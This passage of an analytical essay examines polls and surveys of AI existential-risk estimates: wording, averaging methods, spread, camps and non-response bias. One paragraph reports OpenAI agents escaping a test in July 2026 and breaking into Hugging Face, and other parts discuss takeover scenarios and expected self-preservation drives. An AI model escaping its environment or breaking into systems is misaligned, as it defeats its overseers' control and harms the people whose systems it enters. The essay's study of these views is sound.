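The table also shows that an estimate of risk "given AGI" depends on when the voter expects AGI to arrive. The organiser's probabilities of AGI arriving in each of the five periods were 1%, 8%, 28%, 25% and 38%. Weighting the medians by these gives an overall risk of about 49%. The same medians give 63% for someone who puts 40% on 2025–2030, 35% on the 2030s, 15% on 2040–2060 and 10% on later. A poll's average could therefore rise by more than ten points because voters expect AGI sooner, even if their risk estimates for each period stayed the same.

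The December 2025 post *Quick polls on AGI doom* is weak evidence of a collapse in concern, though its results look like one by that standard. The median probability of a catastrophe with mass loss of life, given AGI, was 15%, from only 12 votes. The median for disempowerment without mass death, which would probably have counted as an existential catastrophe in the 2022 thread, was also 15%, but only five to seven people answered each of the last three questions.

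The post's most useful result came from its first poll, in which 21 people chose the mildest outcome they would still call doom. About 80% did not count disempowerment as doom. The organiser did, and put 15% on mass death and 60% on bloodless disempowerment. Their p(doom) was therefore about 75% by their own definition and 15% by that of most voters. One reader counted 25 question marks in the poll, which was described as quick, and said a proper answer would take many hours.

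A survey's audience can also raise its estimates. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a March 2026 Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Nate Soares of MIRI wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. After the event, the median estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development was 70% among the 89 people who completed both surveys. Attendees at the summit of AI safety leaders had given 25% a month earlier. The Harvard audience had just spent an evening on the case for catastrophe, and "unimpeded" excludes futures in which governments step in.

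In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Forum polls opened soon afterwards, but they can't show whether the incident changed anyone's p(doom). Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) began inviting votes on 30 July in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, on behalf of Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports 1,444 votes across 15 polls, about 96 each, and none of the polls was about the probability of a catastrophe.

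The closest question was whether deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from tools that inspect a model's internal workings. Among the public voters, 84% agreed, while a panel of 14 researchers who had answered privately was almost evenly split. The panel wasn't neutral, though. A commenter counted about five members who mainly study animal welfare or digital sentience, and CaML accepted that it should have stated the panel's leanings more prominently.

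Voters also had trouble with the wording. One reader told CaML that their answers could range from strongly disagree to strongly agree depending on the definitions, and that they would give the results very little weight. Another had changed a vote considerably after reading a comment that explained the question, so visible comments can correct misreadings as well as spread opinions.

Individual changes of mind are easier to find in posts than in polls, and none of the polls above can show them. On 6 August 2026, Robins (2026) explained a rise from 3.38% just over a year earlier in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*. But people whose estimates haven't changed have less reason to write about them, so a collection of such posts would exaggerate how much opinion is shifting.

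### Deciding whether a poll belongs in a trend

Five checks will sort most polls.

1. **Fixed wording.** Every part of the question should match an earlier one, including the answer format. Readers of *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* could also enter their own probabilities for Bensinger's two questions, which is a cheap way to get matching answers from a second group.
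2. **A known route to the link.** The organiser should record where each respondent came from. The link to the December 2025 polls went up on LessWrong several days after they opened, and nobody can tell which votes came from there. The site matters, because in a companion poll on dates the median year for AGI was 2035 on the Forum and 2030 on LessWrong.
3. **Hidden votes.** Nobody should see other answers before giving their own.
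4. **Enough answers.** If 12 voters were a random sample, a 95% interval for the true median would run from the third-lowest answer to the third-highest. With five voters, even the whole range from lowest to highest falls just short of 95%. The 43 votes on AGI in the 2030s give an interval of 52–75% around the median of 65%. Volunteers are not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.
5. **Published data.** Individual answers let other people recalculate a median, remove double votes and compare subgroups. To keep this compatible with hidden votes, an organiser can publish the answers after voting closes, with the names removed.

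| Poll | Answers | Route to the link | Votes hidden | Individual answers public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong thread, 2020 | 8 | One site | No | Yes |
| Thread on AGI dates, 2022 | 40–43 | Two sites, mixed together | No | Yes |
| Open survey, October 2022 | 42 | Recorded | Yes | 37 of 42 |
| *Quick polls on AGI doom*, 2025 | 5–21 | Two sites, mixed together | No | Yes |

All four fail the first check because no two of them share a question. The October 2022 survey does best on the other checks. It could still become the first point in a trend if someone repeated it word for word, posted it on the same three sites, and compared Astral Codex Ten readers in one round with those in the other.

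## Telling a general shift from a growing split

An average can rise because most people became more worried, or because some became much more worried while others relaxed. Take two invented groups of five people, both of which answered 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% last year. Each person's new answer appears in the same order:

| | Answers this year | Mean | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
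| Group A | 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 40% | 30% | 30% | 25–35% |
| Group B | 2%, 5%, 30%, 50%, 63% | 30% | 30% | 5–50% |

The mean and median estimates rose from 20% to 30% in both groups. Everyone in Group A raised their estimate by ten points. In Group B, two people came to think a catastrophe was very unlikely, and two came to think it was at least 50% likely. Someone who had only the averages would report the same rise in concern for both groups.

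### Three ways to average

For *n* answers, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the formula for the mean is:

mean = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

The median is the middle answer or, if *n* is even, the point halfway between the two middle answers.

The **geometric mean of odds** starts by turning each probability into odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. Multiply all the odds together, take the *n*th root, and turn the result back into a probability:

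*o* = *p* / (1 − *p*) for each answer

*G* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

pooled probability = *G* / (1 + *G*)

This gives the same result as averaging the logarithms of the odds, so the method also goes by the name of averaging log odds.

Ten invented people answer as follows:

| Answer | 1% | 4% | 5% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 25% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds | 1/99 | 1/24 | 1/19 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 4 | 19 |

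The ten answers add up to 300, so the mean is 30%. The two middle answers are 10% and 20%, so the median is 15%. In the product of the odds, 19 cancels 1/19 and 4 cancels 1/4, which leaves 1/577,368. The tenth root of that is about 0.265, which converts to a probability of 0.265/1.265, or about 21%.

A year later, the person at 50% has moved to 80%, and one of the two people at 10% has moved to 1%. The mean rises from 30% to 32%, because one answer went up by 30 points and the other went down by nine. The geometric mean of odds falls from 21% to 19%, because the first change multiplied that person's odds by 4 and the second divided the other person's odds by 11. The median stays at 15%. A writer could truthfully report that concern had risen, fallen or stayed the same, depending on which of these averages they used.

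### Which average suits beliefs about catastrophe?

The case for pooling odds is strongest when people hold different evidence about the same thing. If everyone then reacts to new information in the same way, for example by doubling their odds, the pooled odds double too. Neither the mean nor the median has this property in general. Two large comparisons on forecasting questions found that the geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the mean or the median. Those questions had known answers, but nobody can score a forecast of human extinction this way.

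*Average probabilities, not log odds* takes the opposite side. In one of its examples, one expert says 10%, another says 1%, and a listener has no idea which to trust. The mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2%. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, the correct probability is 5.5%.

The difference can be much larger. Suppose one surveyor thinks a house has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight, and another puts the chance at one in ten trillion. The geometric mean of odds gives about one in three million, which would make the house safe to sleep in, but the arithmetic mean is 25%, and most people would sleep elsewhere at that risk.

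So the choice between pooled odds and the mean depends on what people disagree about. People who share a picture of AI development but have read different papers are like forecasters with different evidence, so pooled odds suit them. People who disagree about whether advanced AI would have goals of its own are more like the two surveyors. Much of the disagreement in the concerned community seems to be of this second kind, which favours the mean for anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

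The geometric mean of odds is also very sensitive to low answers in surveys. If the person who answered 1% had written 0.01% instead, the mean of the ten answers would fall by a tenth of a point, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 21% to 14%. A single answer of 0% would make it zero. Few people can tell a 1-in-100 risk from a 1-in-10,000 risk by introspection, so much of the movement would come from how they write small numbers. The mean is instead sensitive to very high answers. In the October 2022 survey, the mean of the synthetic forecasts was 9.65%, while their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%.

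The median is the least affected by outliers and the easiest to compare between surveys, but it doesn't reflect how far the highest and lowest estimates are from the middle. For the 43 numerical answers to Bensinger's misalignment question in 2021, the median is 30%, the geometric mean of odds is 37% and the mean is 40%.

### Did the answers spread out between 2021 and 2026?

A split would widen the spread of estimates, but so can a general shift. If all ten invented people double their odds, the person at 1% moves to 2% and the person at 25% moves to 40%. The range of the middle half of answers widens from 6–44% to 12–60%, even though everyone reacted to the news in the same way. Dividing the odds at the 75th percentile by the odds at the 25th largely avoids this problem. For the ten people, this ratio is between 11 and 12 both before and after the shift.

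The table gives these measures for Bensinger's published answers and for the 2026 summit survey.

| | 2021, safety-research question | 2021, misalignment question | 2021, misalignment question without MIRI staff | 2026 summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 43 | 43 | 38 | 59 |
| Median | 20% | 30% | 30% | 25% |
| Middle half | 10–49% | 15–62% | 13–50% | 14–50% |
| Ratio of odds at the quartiles | 9 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
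| Standard deviation | 28 points | 29 points | 26 points | 24 points |
| Below 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| 70% or above | 14% | 21% | 13% | 15% |

The 2026 answers are slightly closer together on every measure than the answers to the misalignment question, which is the closer match in wording. If both surveys had sampled the same population, their standard deviations would differ by this much roughly one time in ten, so the narrowing may be due to chance.

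Leaving out the five MIRI respondents from 2021 removes nearly all of the difference. The middle half of the remaining answers runs from 13% to 50%, almost exactly as in 2026, and the share at 70% or above is two percentage points lower than in 2026. The simplest explanation for the narrowing is that people with MIRI's views made up a smaller share of respondents in 2026, which fits the complaint that the summit's guests came disproportionately from a different circle.

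Other differences could also have made the 2026 answers look closer together. Only two of the 2021 answers were below 5%, at 2% and 3%. The 2026 question covered disasters from any cause, and adding Ord's estimate of about three points for pandemics and nuclear war would put both people above 5% even if neither had changed their mind. Guests with unusual estimates may also have been less willing to let the organisers publish their answers.

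In 2021, 18 of the 43 respondents (42%) had already answered 50% or above on the misalignment question, so the secondary cluster the 2026 organisers noticed in that range is not clear evidence of an emerging camp. In both years, 50% was an attractive answer for someone who was very worried but had no better way to be precise. The 2021 answers were also spread across the middle of the range, with 15 of the 43 from 30% to 60% and no gap wider than ten points between neighbouring answers.

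The LessWrong census gives some support to the idea of a growing split, though its question isn't only about AI. The ratio of the odds at the upper quartile to the odds at the lower quartile was about 7 in 2014, 17 in the 2022 round (held in early 2023), 9 in December 2023 and 17 again in 2024. So readers were further apart in early 2023 than in 2014, but the ratio has varied too much since then to show a trend.

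The instructions to respondents can also change the spread of answers. One reader of *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, surprised by how far apart the answers were, suggested asking each person for two numbers, one for their "inside view", based only on their own reasoning, and one that also took into account what other informed people think. The reader predicted that the second set would be closer together. Neither survey distinguished the two, so a community that became less willing to defer to others would look more divided even if everyone's own reasoning stayed the same.

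### Camps that follow employers

The clearest division in any of these surveys is between MIRI staff and everyone else. On the misalignment question, the lowest of the five MIRI answers was 66%, while the highest among the 22 people who named another employer was 63%. All nine answers at 70% or above came from MIRI staff or from people who left the employer field blank. Whether someone worked at MIRI accounts for 57% of the variance in answers among the 27 people who named an employer.

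Five people are a small sample, but a gap with no overlap is hard to explain by chance. The gap already existed in 2021, however, and showing that it has grown would take a later survey that breaks down estimates by employer. The published results from 2026 do not include that breakdown.

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, surveyed its staff in April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out, and received 23 responses (Conjecture 2023). Respondents gave a median probability of 70%, and a mean of 59%, that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. For the same outcome caused by AI in any way, including deliberate misuse, the median was 80% and the mean 71%. Nobody answered below 10% on either question. The questions had no time limit, but Maris Sala, who ran the survey, suspected that respondents were thinking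 of roughly this century.

A few low answers at Conjecture pulled the mean below the median, which is unusual for surveys of the concerned community. The staff's high estimates don't seem to come from expecting AGI unusually early. Most expected it in 2030 or 2035, while the forecasting site Metaculus, whose prediction they had probably seen, gave 2031.

Conjecture's median of 70% for loss of control matches the median of MIRI staff on a similar question two years earlier, but it isn't independent confirmation. A commenter on *Conjecture internal survey*, the LessWrong post of the results, pointed out that the company's founder put the risk at something like 90% and had started the company to do alignment work in a world where AGI would arrive soon. Organisations tend to attract people who agree with their leaders, so a survey like this would probably give similar numbers whether or not the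 danger was real. The commenter thought the same figures from staff at Facebook's AI lab would be much stronger evidence.

Staff surveys at single organisations are therefore a good way to find camps, though they measure them poorly. If ten pessimists leave ten different employers to found a company, its first staff survey will show a high median that no earlier survey showed, even though nobody has become more pessimistic. Conjecture's 23 responses come from one date, so they can't show whether its staff were becoming more or less pessimistic.

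### Clusters of belief

Another kind of evidence is whether people who hold one belief about AI also tend to hold certain others. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 AI experts and surveyed the 111 who responded, most of them academics who publish on machine learning. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5, and their answers grouped into two outlooks. People with the "controllable tool" outlook thought that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that we could always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People with the "uncontrollable agent" outlook expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe.

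Field's respondents also read a short passage, such as a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell or an ordinary news article about AI misuse, and then rated the statements again. Their answers barely changed, which Field took as a sign that the two outlooks are stable.

This is weaker evidence for two camps than it appears. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that threshold one belief explains only about 6% of the variation in the other. The beliefs would also be correlated if people fell along a single spectrum from unworried to very worried, with most somewhere in the middle. Establishing separate camps would require showing that few people hold a mixture of the two outlooks, and the correlations can't show that.

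The survey also provides little evidence about a division inside the concerned community, because it mostly compares that community with outsiders. Only about 9% of the people who stated their occupation were safety researchers, and most of those came from the Cambridge fellowship programme in which Field did the research. All nine average ratings he reports for safety researchers are multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from seven people. The safety researchers disagreed strongly with the statement that others overstate catastrophic risks (1.57 on average), while academics (3.27) and people in industry (3.57) leaned towards agreeing. Respondents weren't asked for a probability in any of the nine statements, so there is no p(doom) to compare with other surveys.

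Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many of the 43% who thought that others overstate those risks must therefore have agreed.

### Different fears behind similar numbers

Two people can agree on p(doom) and disagree about almost all the assumptions behind it. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a report from the research organisation FAR AI, draws on 17 interviews with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven interviewees accepted some version of the usual story, in which a misaligned AI seizes control, and two explicitly rejected it.

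The others' fears varied widely. Daniel Filan imagined AIs running an economy that hardly needs human work, with people ending up in something like a wildlife preserve, perhaps Australia. Gillian Hadfield worried about AIs that don't follow social and legal rules. As these AIs spread through banks and courts, people would stop trusting those institutions, and the economy could collapse in a way that is hard to reverse. Alex Turner thought an AI might take over if a person told it to, but not because it had misunderstood its instructions or formed strange plans of its own.

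Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1% and the chance of permanent, extreme inequality at around 5%. If a community gradually came to share her priorities, its answers to a question about takeover would show falling concern, while its answers to a question about all existential catastrophes might not change.

The interviewer concluded that the field was more split on many important questions than an outsider might think. He had picked interviewees partly for diversity of opinion, which contributed to that impression. He also asked them to answer from their own model of the world instead of deferring to others, which tends to exaggerate disagreement. However, the most pessimistic camp is missing, because he approached several people at MIRI and none was available. The interviews happened only once, so they can't show whether the range of fears was growing.

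### Tegmark's two camps

In October 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark argued in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* that the community had been dividing for years. He described a Camp A that wants to "race to superintelligence safely", usually because its members think somebody will build it anyway, and a Camp B that doesn't want a race. He thought Camp A tended to favour voluntary commitments by companies, while Camp B tended to favour binding safety standards like those for medicines.

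His main evidence was who had signed two public statements. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2025 he invited the chief executives of every leading American AI company to sign a new statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, and none did.

That is good evidence that the two statements divide people differently. It doesn't show that anybody's view changed between 2023 and 2025, because someone could have believed all along both that extinction is a serious risk and that a ban is a bad idea. Signatures are also a rough measure of opinion. Tegmark mentioned a person at a top company who would have signed but feared for their career. An OpenAI employee replied that they thought colleagues could sign without harm, and that they hadn't signed mainly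 because nobody agrees on what counts as superintelligence and a ban might push development into secrecy. Another reader had signed in 2023 and liked the new statement's first clause, but objected to making the decision depend on public support.

Several readers of Tegmark's post thought two camps were too few. One was annoyed that his own position did not fit either. He wanted strong efforts at global coordination, serious investment in safety in case those efforts failed, and no unilateral halt by a relatively responsible developer. Others agreed the disagreement was real but worried that asking people which side they were on would deepen it. If they were right, the post could have helped create some of the division it described.

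Supporters replied that the old alliance had concealed an important difference. They argued that people who want to stop the development of superintelligence and people who want to build it carefully have incompatible goals. A member who shared *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* on the Effective Altruism Forum placed most of effective altruism's money, power and influence in Camp A, and said that they no longer really thought of themselves as an effective altruist for that reason.

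### The size of the risk and what to do about it

Tegmark's camps differ over what to do, which is related to p(doom) but distinct from it. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* (2025), a reply to Tegmark, replaces his camps with two plans that a person could support at the same time. Plan 1 is to get countries to agree to stop the race, and to build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make things go as well as possible if the race continues. People who think a race would probably end in catastrophe are more likely to work on Plan 1. People who think a modest safety effort would probably be enough are more likely to work on Plan 2, but so are pessimists who consider an international agreement even harder than alignment.

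A simple calculation shows how the estimate and the plan can come apart. Let *r* be the risk if the race continues and *s* the risk after a successful pause. Suppose that a person's work on a pause would raise its chance of success by *q*, and that the same effort put into safety research would reduce the risk by *d*. Working on the pause is then the better choice if

*q* × (*r* − *s*) > *d*

The numbers below are for a large organisation, since one person's effect would be tiny.

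| | Risk with a race (*r*) | Risk after a pause (*s*) | Added chance of a pause (*q*) | Benefit of pause work | Benefit of safety work (*d*) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 60% | 20% | 2% | 0.8 points | 2 points | Safety research |
| Omar | 10% | 2% | 30% | 2.4 points | 1 point | A pause |

Lena's p(doom) is six times Omar's, yet Tegmark's scheme would probably put her in Camp A and him in Camp B. If governments suddenly became open to a treaty, Lena's *q* might rise to 10%, which would make pause work worth 4 points. She would change her plans without changing her p(doom). A survey of preferred policies would show a large shift in opinion that would not appear in a survey of risk estimates.

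The FAR AI interviews contain real disagreements of this sort. Belrose opposed a pause because she expected it to leave researchers testing alignment ideas on weak models, make progress more abrupt once the pause ended, and push research into places with looser rules. Ben Cottier wanted more time because he doubted that anyone would find a good alignment strategy quickly. Turner would have preferred slower progress but rejected the proposals for a pause because he thought the threats used to justify them were baseless. Belrose and Turner would both count as opponents of a pause, but she objected to its likely effects, while he disputed the size of a particular risk.

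Funding also affects the choice. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* argues that Plan 2 receives far more money, so extra money might do more good on Plan 1, even in the view of someone with more hope for Plan 2. One commenter agreed that the choice should depend more on which work is neglected than on how likely catastrophe seems. By that reasoning, a community whose members all had the same p(doom) would still divide its efforts, and someone counting the people working on each plan would see two camps.

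## Allowing for who was asked and who answered

Every average and spread so far describes only the people whose answers an organiser collected and published. Of the roughly 117 people who received Bensinger's form in 2021, 73 did not reply. Their answers could have raised or lowered his averages.

Views about AI risk can affect the sample at five points. People choose whether to enter the field, organisers choose whom to ask, recipients choose whether to open the survey and whether to answer the question about risk, and respondents choose whether to let the organiser publish their answer.

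### Where views affect the sample

Worry about AI draws people into the field, which almost certainly pushes its estimates up. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" caused by AI was 5%, and the mean was 16%. Guests at the 2026 summit gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% on a similar question. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, the organisers' write-up of the summit answers, noted that this kind of selection leaves out people who worry about AI's present harms. They often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

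Choosing to attend a single event can skew a sample as strongly as choosing a career. The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the event began, on a question adapted from the one the AI researchers answered. Kestin and Soares attribute the gap between the two groups partly to who attended, and also to the word "unimpeded", the use of answer brackets, and more than two years of progress in AI.

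The organiser's list can push estimates either way, as the complaints about the 2026 guest list showed. In the discussion under *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger guessed that his own list had more alignment researchers who had never thought much about forecasting, while the list that Clarke and colleagues used had more people who had spent a day on a careful estimate but worked mainly on something else, such as biosecurity. A commenter who had received the 2020 survey suggested that less expert recipients defer to what they take to be the expert consensus. If experts understate their worries in public, these recipients' answers would be too low.

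*Expert Survey* (2025), which reports 53 experts' views on research priorities in AI reliability and security, mentions that recipients may have forwarded the survey to people the organisers had not approached. People tend to forward surveys to their friends, so forwarding brings in respondents who think alike. It also makes the response rate impossible to calculate.

Most people drop out before they see a question. Grace and colleagues published the numbers for 2023:

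| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Working email addresses | 18,459 |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 |
| Finished | 2,650 |

About 97% of those who didn't answer never opened the survey, and the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Their views on extinction could have affected their decision only if they guessed that the survey would ask about it, for example because they recognised the organisers. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey, describes a rough test of this. In 2022 the group sent invitations under different names and logos, including MIRI's, and saw no systematic difference in response rates.

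Surveys of the concerned community don't have this protection. Everyone who opened Bensinger's form knew from its title what it was about.

Some sceptics refuse to answer surveys. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, called a 2012 questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes three reactions to the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them were written from the doomers' perspective. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, answered and later regretted it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored the email, as she does most requests for work from strangers. She suspected that people who reply are more junior or keener to be heard.

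These are only anecdotes, but the little systematic evidence is consistent with them. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined explain why, and twelve did. Two of them wanted to prevent advocacy for slowing AI and attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems", which they expected such research to cause.

Very worried people also have reasons not to answer surveys. Someone who expects AGI in three years may not want to spend half an hour on a questionnaire, and Bensinger thought that longer surveys filter out busy people. Others may fear that a high published figure would encourage companies and governments to race. Bensinger also suspected that people who are pessimistic about AI are often pessimistic about public debate, so the most worried researchers may expect the least good from publishing their numbers.

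The best available check on whether worried people answer more often is the response rate of MIRI's staff, the most worried group in his survey. Five of the 17 MIRI staff who received the form (29%) replied and named their employer, as did 22 of the other 100 recipients. If MIRI staff left the employer field blank as often as other respondents, they were about 1.3 times as likely as the others to reply. If none of the forms with that field blank came from MIRI, its staff were only three-quarters as likely to reply. If all five of those forms with answers of 70% or more came from MIRI, they were 1.7 times as likely. The numbers are small, but there is no sign in them that worried people were several times more likely to answer.

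Skipping the risk question is a smaller problem. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts also considered a worst case, in which the least worried 5% of respondents quit early and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the second question about extinction. The true medians would then be at the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the recorded answers, which are both still 5%. The LessWrong census leaves more room for bias, since 12% to 15% of respondents skipped the catastrophe question in each of the three rounds from 2022 to 2024. Those who skipped it may have no opinion, and there is no evidence on which way their answers would lean.

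The last step, agreeing to publication, could also bias the results in either direction. A summit guest with an estimate of 90% might fear starting a panic, and one with an estimate of 1% might not want colleagues or funders to guess who wrote it. Publishing the mean and median of all answers, including those from people who refused to have theirs published individually, would remove this bias without identifying anyone. Clarke and colleagues kept all individual answers private and still reported the averages.

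### Bounds that need no assumption

Even without knowing anything about the people who didn't reply, it is possible to say how far they could have moved the mean. Let *r* be the response rate, *m* the mean of the answers received, and *u* the mean of the answers that the others would have given. Then

mean for everyone asked = *r* × *m* + (1 − *r*) × *u*

Nobody knows *u*, but it must lie between 0% and 100% because it is a mean of probabilities. Setting *u* to 0% gives the lowest possible overall mean, *r* × *m*, and setting it to 100% gives the highest, *r* × *m* + (1 − *r*). The width of this range therefore equals the share of people who didn't answer.

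| | Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | Bensinger, 2021 (misalignment question) |
|---|---|---|
| Asked | 135 | 117 |
| Answered | 75 | 44 |
| Response rate | 56% | 38% |
| Mean answer | 23% | 40% |
| Lowest possible mean for everyone asked | 13% | 15% |
| Highest possible mean for everyone asked | 57% | 77% |

The two ranges overlap from 15% to 57%, so the 17-point gap between the published means is compatible with no gap between the two lists, or with a gap in the opposite direction.

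The extremes are far-fetched, since they require dozens of people who work on AI risk to be certain that a catastrophe will or won't happen. A narrower range requires an assumption about the people who didn't reply. If they would have averaged between 10% and 60% in both surveys, the mean for everyone asked would be 17–39% in 2020 and 21–53% in 2021, and the ranges would still overlap.

Non-response could have produced the whole gap between the 2020 mean of 23% and the 2021 mean of 40%. The mean for everyone on the 2021 list would have been 23% if the 73 people who ignored Bensinger's form would have averaged 13%. That is well below the average of those who replied, but many people in the field hold such views. Even so, the mix of organisations and the list of answer options are likelier causes of the gap.

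Medians are harder to bound than means. If fewer than half the people asked reply, the median for the whole group could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. This was the case in 2021, when the median reply was 30%. In 2020, 75 of the 135 people asked replied, so the median for the whole group must lie between the eighth-lowest and eighth-highest answers, which Clarke and colleagues have not published.

The 59 published answers to the 2026 survey have a mean of 34%. If the organisers asked about 160 people, the mean for everyone asked could be anywhere from 13% to 76%, depending on what the others would have answered. The ranges for the two earlier surveys overlap between 15% and 57%, which falls entirely within the 2026 range, so the mean could have stayed the same from 2020 to 2026.

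### If worried people are more likely to answer

A milder correction assumes that worried people answer at *k* times the rate of everyone else. Suppose that a share *p* of the people asked are worried. Among those who reply, the worried share will be

*s* = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*))

If 40% of respondents are worried and *k* is 3, the true share is 0.4 / (0.4 + 3 × 0.6), or about 18%.

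In January 2024, Grace presented the AI Impacts results to the Effective Altruism Forum in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace 2024). A reader posting as lilly doubted that a survey with a 15% response rate could show what AI researchers think, arguing that unconcerned researchers may not have opened it and would have answered differently. About 40% of respondents had given a probability of at least 10% to extinction or something similarly bad. Paul Christiano replied that if concerned researchers had been three times as likely to respond, the real share would be about 20%.

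Christiano thought a threefold effect was implausibly large, because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. The biggest differences between demographic groups, such as academics and people in industry, were about 1.5-fold, and he expected any effect of people's views to be no larger. If the survey found 40%, the true figure could then be anywhere from about 30% to 50%, since the bias might be in either direction. He added that a correction from 40% to 20% would be comparable to other sources of error in the survey.

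lilly replied that surveys with response rates below about 70% generally raise concerns about non-response, and that several leading medical journals reject surveys below 60% or 65%. By that standard, Clarke and colleagues' 56% would fail too. lilly also thought that the people who respond probably earn less than those who don't, and are more likely to know the organisers' earlier work. Grace wondered why lilly was so sure that many researchers were unconcerned. lilly's impression came from conversations with two computer science professors, one of whom had said that the results didn't match the opinions of friends and colleagues.

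Later evidence from AI Impacts mostly favours Christiano. People in AI safety do seem keener to take part, and a handful wrote in to check that their colleagues had been invited. But only about 10% of respondents had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and the median risk was also 5% among those who had thought about the subject only a little or very little. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were under-represented and gave higher risk estimates, so correcting for that would raise the overall figure. This evidence can't rule out a group of sceptics who never opened the email.

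Christiano's main argument is weaker for surveys of the concerned community, since the people who received Bensinger's form knew that it was about existential risk. On the misalignment question, 34 of 43 respondents (79%) gave more than 10%. If people with such estimates had been three times as likely to reply as the others, the true share would be 56%. That is close to the 2020 survey's maximum of 49%, which assumes no such bias in that survey. The reply rates of MIRI staff make a factor of about 1.5 more believable, which would put the true share at 72%.

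When organisers know how many people they asked in each group, they can use real response rates instead of guessing *k*. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. Respondents estimated the chance that AI able to do most human jobs, assuming it would exist one day, would in the long run cause an existential catastrophe.

| Group | Asked | Answered | Response rate | Mean estimate |
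|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% |

The published mean for everyone who answered is 18%. Weighting each group by the number of people asked instead gives

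(88 × 18 + 111 × 24 + 250 × 6 + 100 × 8) / 549 ≈ 12%

So unequal response rates produced a third of the headline figure. Conference attendees may have replied more often because they knew who was writing to them, since Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, and not because of their views on AI. The calculation still assumes that, within each group, the people who didn't answer resemble those who did.

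### When the bias cancels out of a trend

If every survey overstates concern by the same amount, the difference between two surveys is still right. Christiano made this point in the forum exchange, where he thought non-response did less harm to comparisons over time than to the estimates themselves. The formula above gives a more exact version. A share can be turned into odds by dividing it by the remainder, and then

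observed odds = *k* × true odds

If *k* stays the same, the observed odds rise or fall by the same factor as the true odds, so the direction of a trend survives. Its size in percentage points doesn't. If *k* changes, a trend can appear from nowhere:

| | True share worried | *k* | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 18% | 3 | 40% |
| Later survey, same bias | 25% | 3 | 50% |
| Later survey, smaller bias | 18% | 1.5 | 25% |

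If a later survey has the same bias as an earlier one, a true rise of seven points in concern can look like a rise of ten. Concern can also appear to fall by fifteen points when nobody's view has changed, if the later survey is less biased.

*k* can change with survey design choices such as whether the invitation names the subject, who signs it, whether it offers payment, how long the survey takes and how many reminders follow. Grace and colleagues kept most of these the same in 2022 and 2023, when their response rates were 17% and 15%. They expanded from two publication venues to six, but found that respondents from the original two had much the same opinions as the full sample. Their results are therefore far better suited to measuring a trend than those of the community surveys, whose organiser, list and invitation all changed between 2020, 2021 and 2026.

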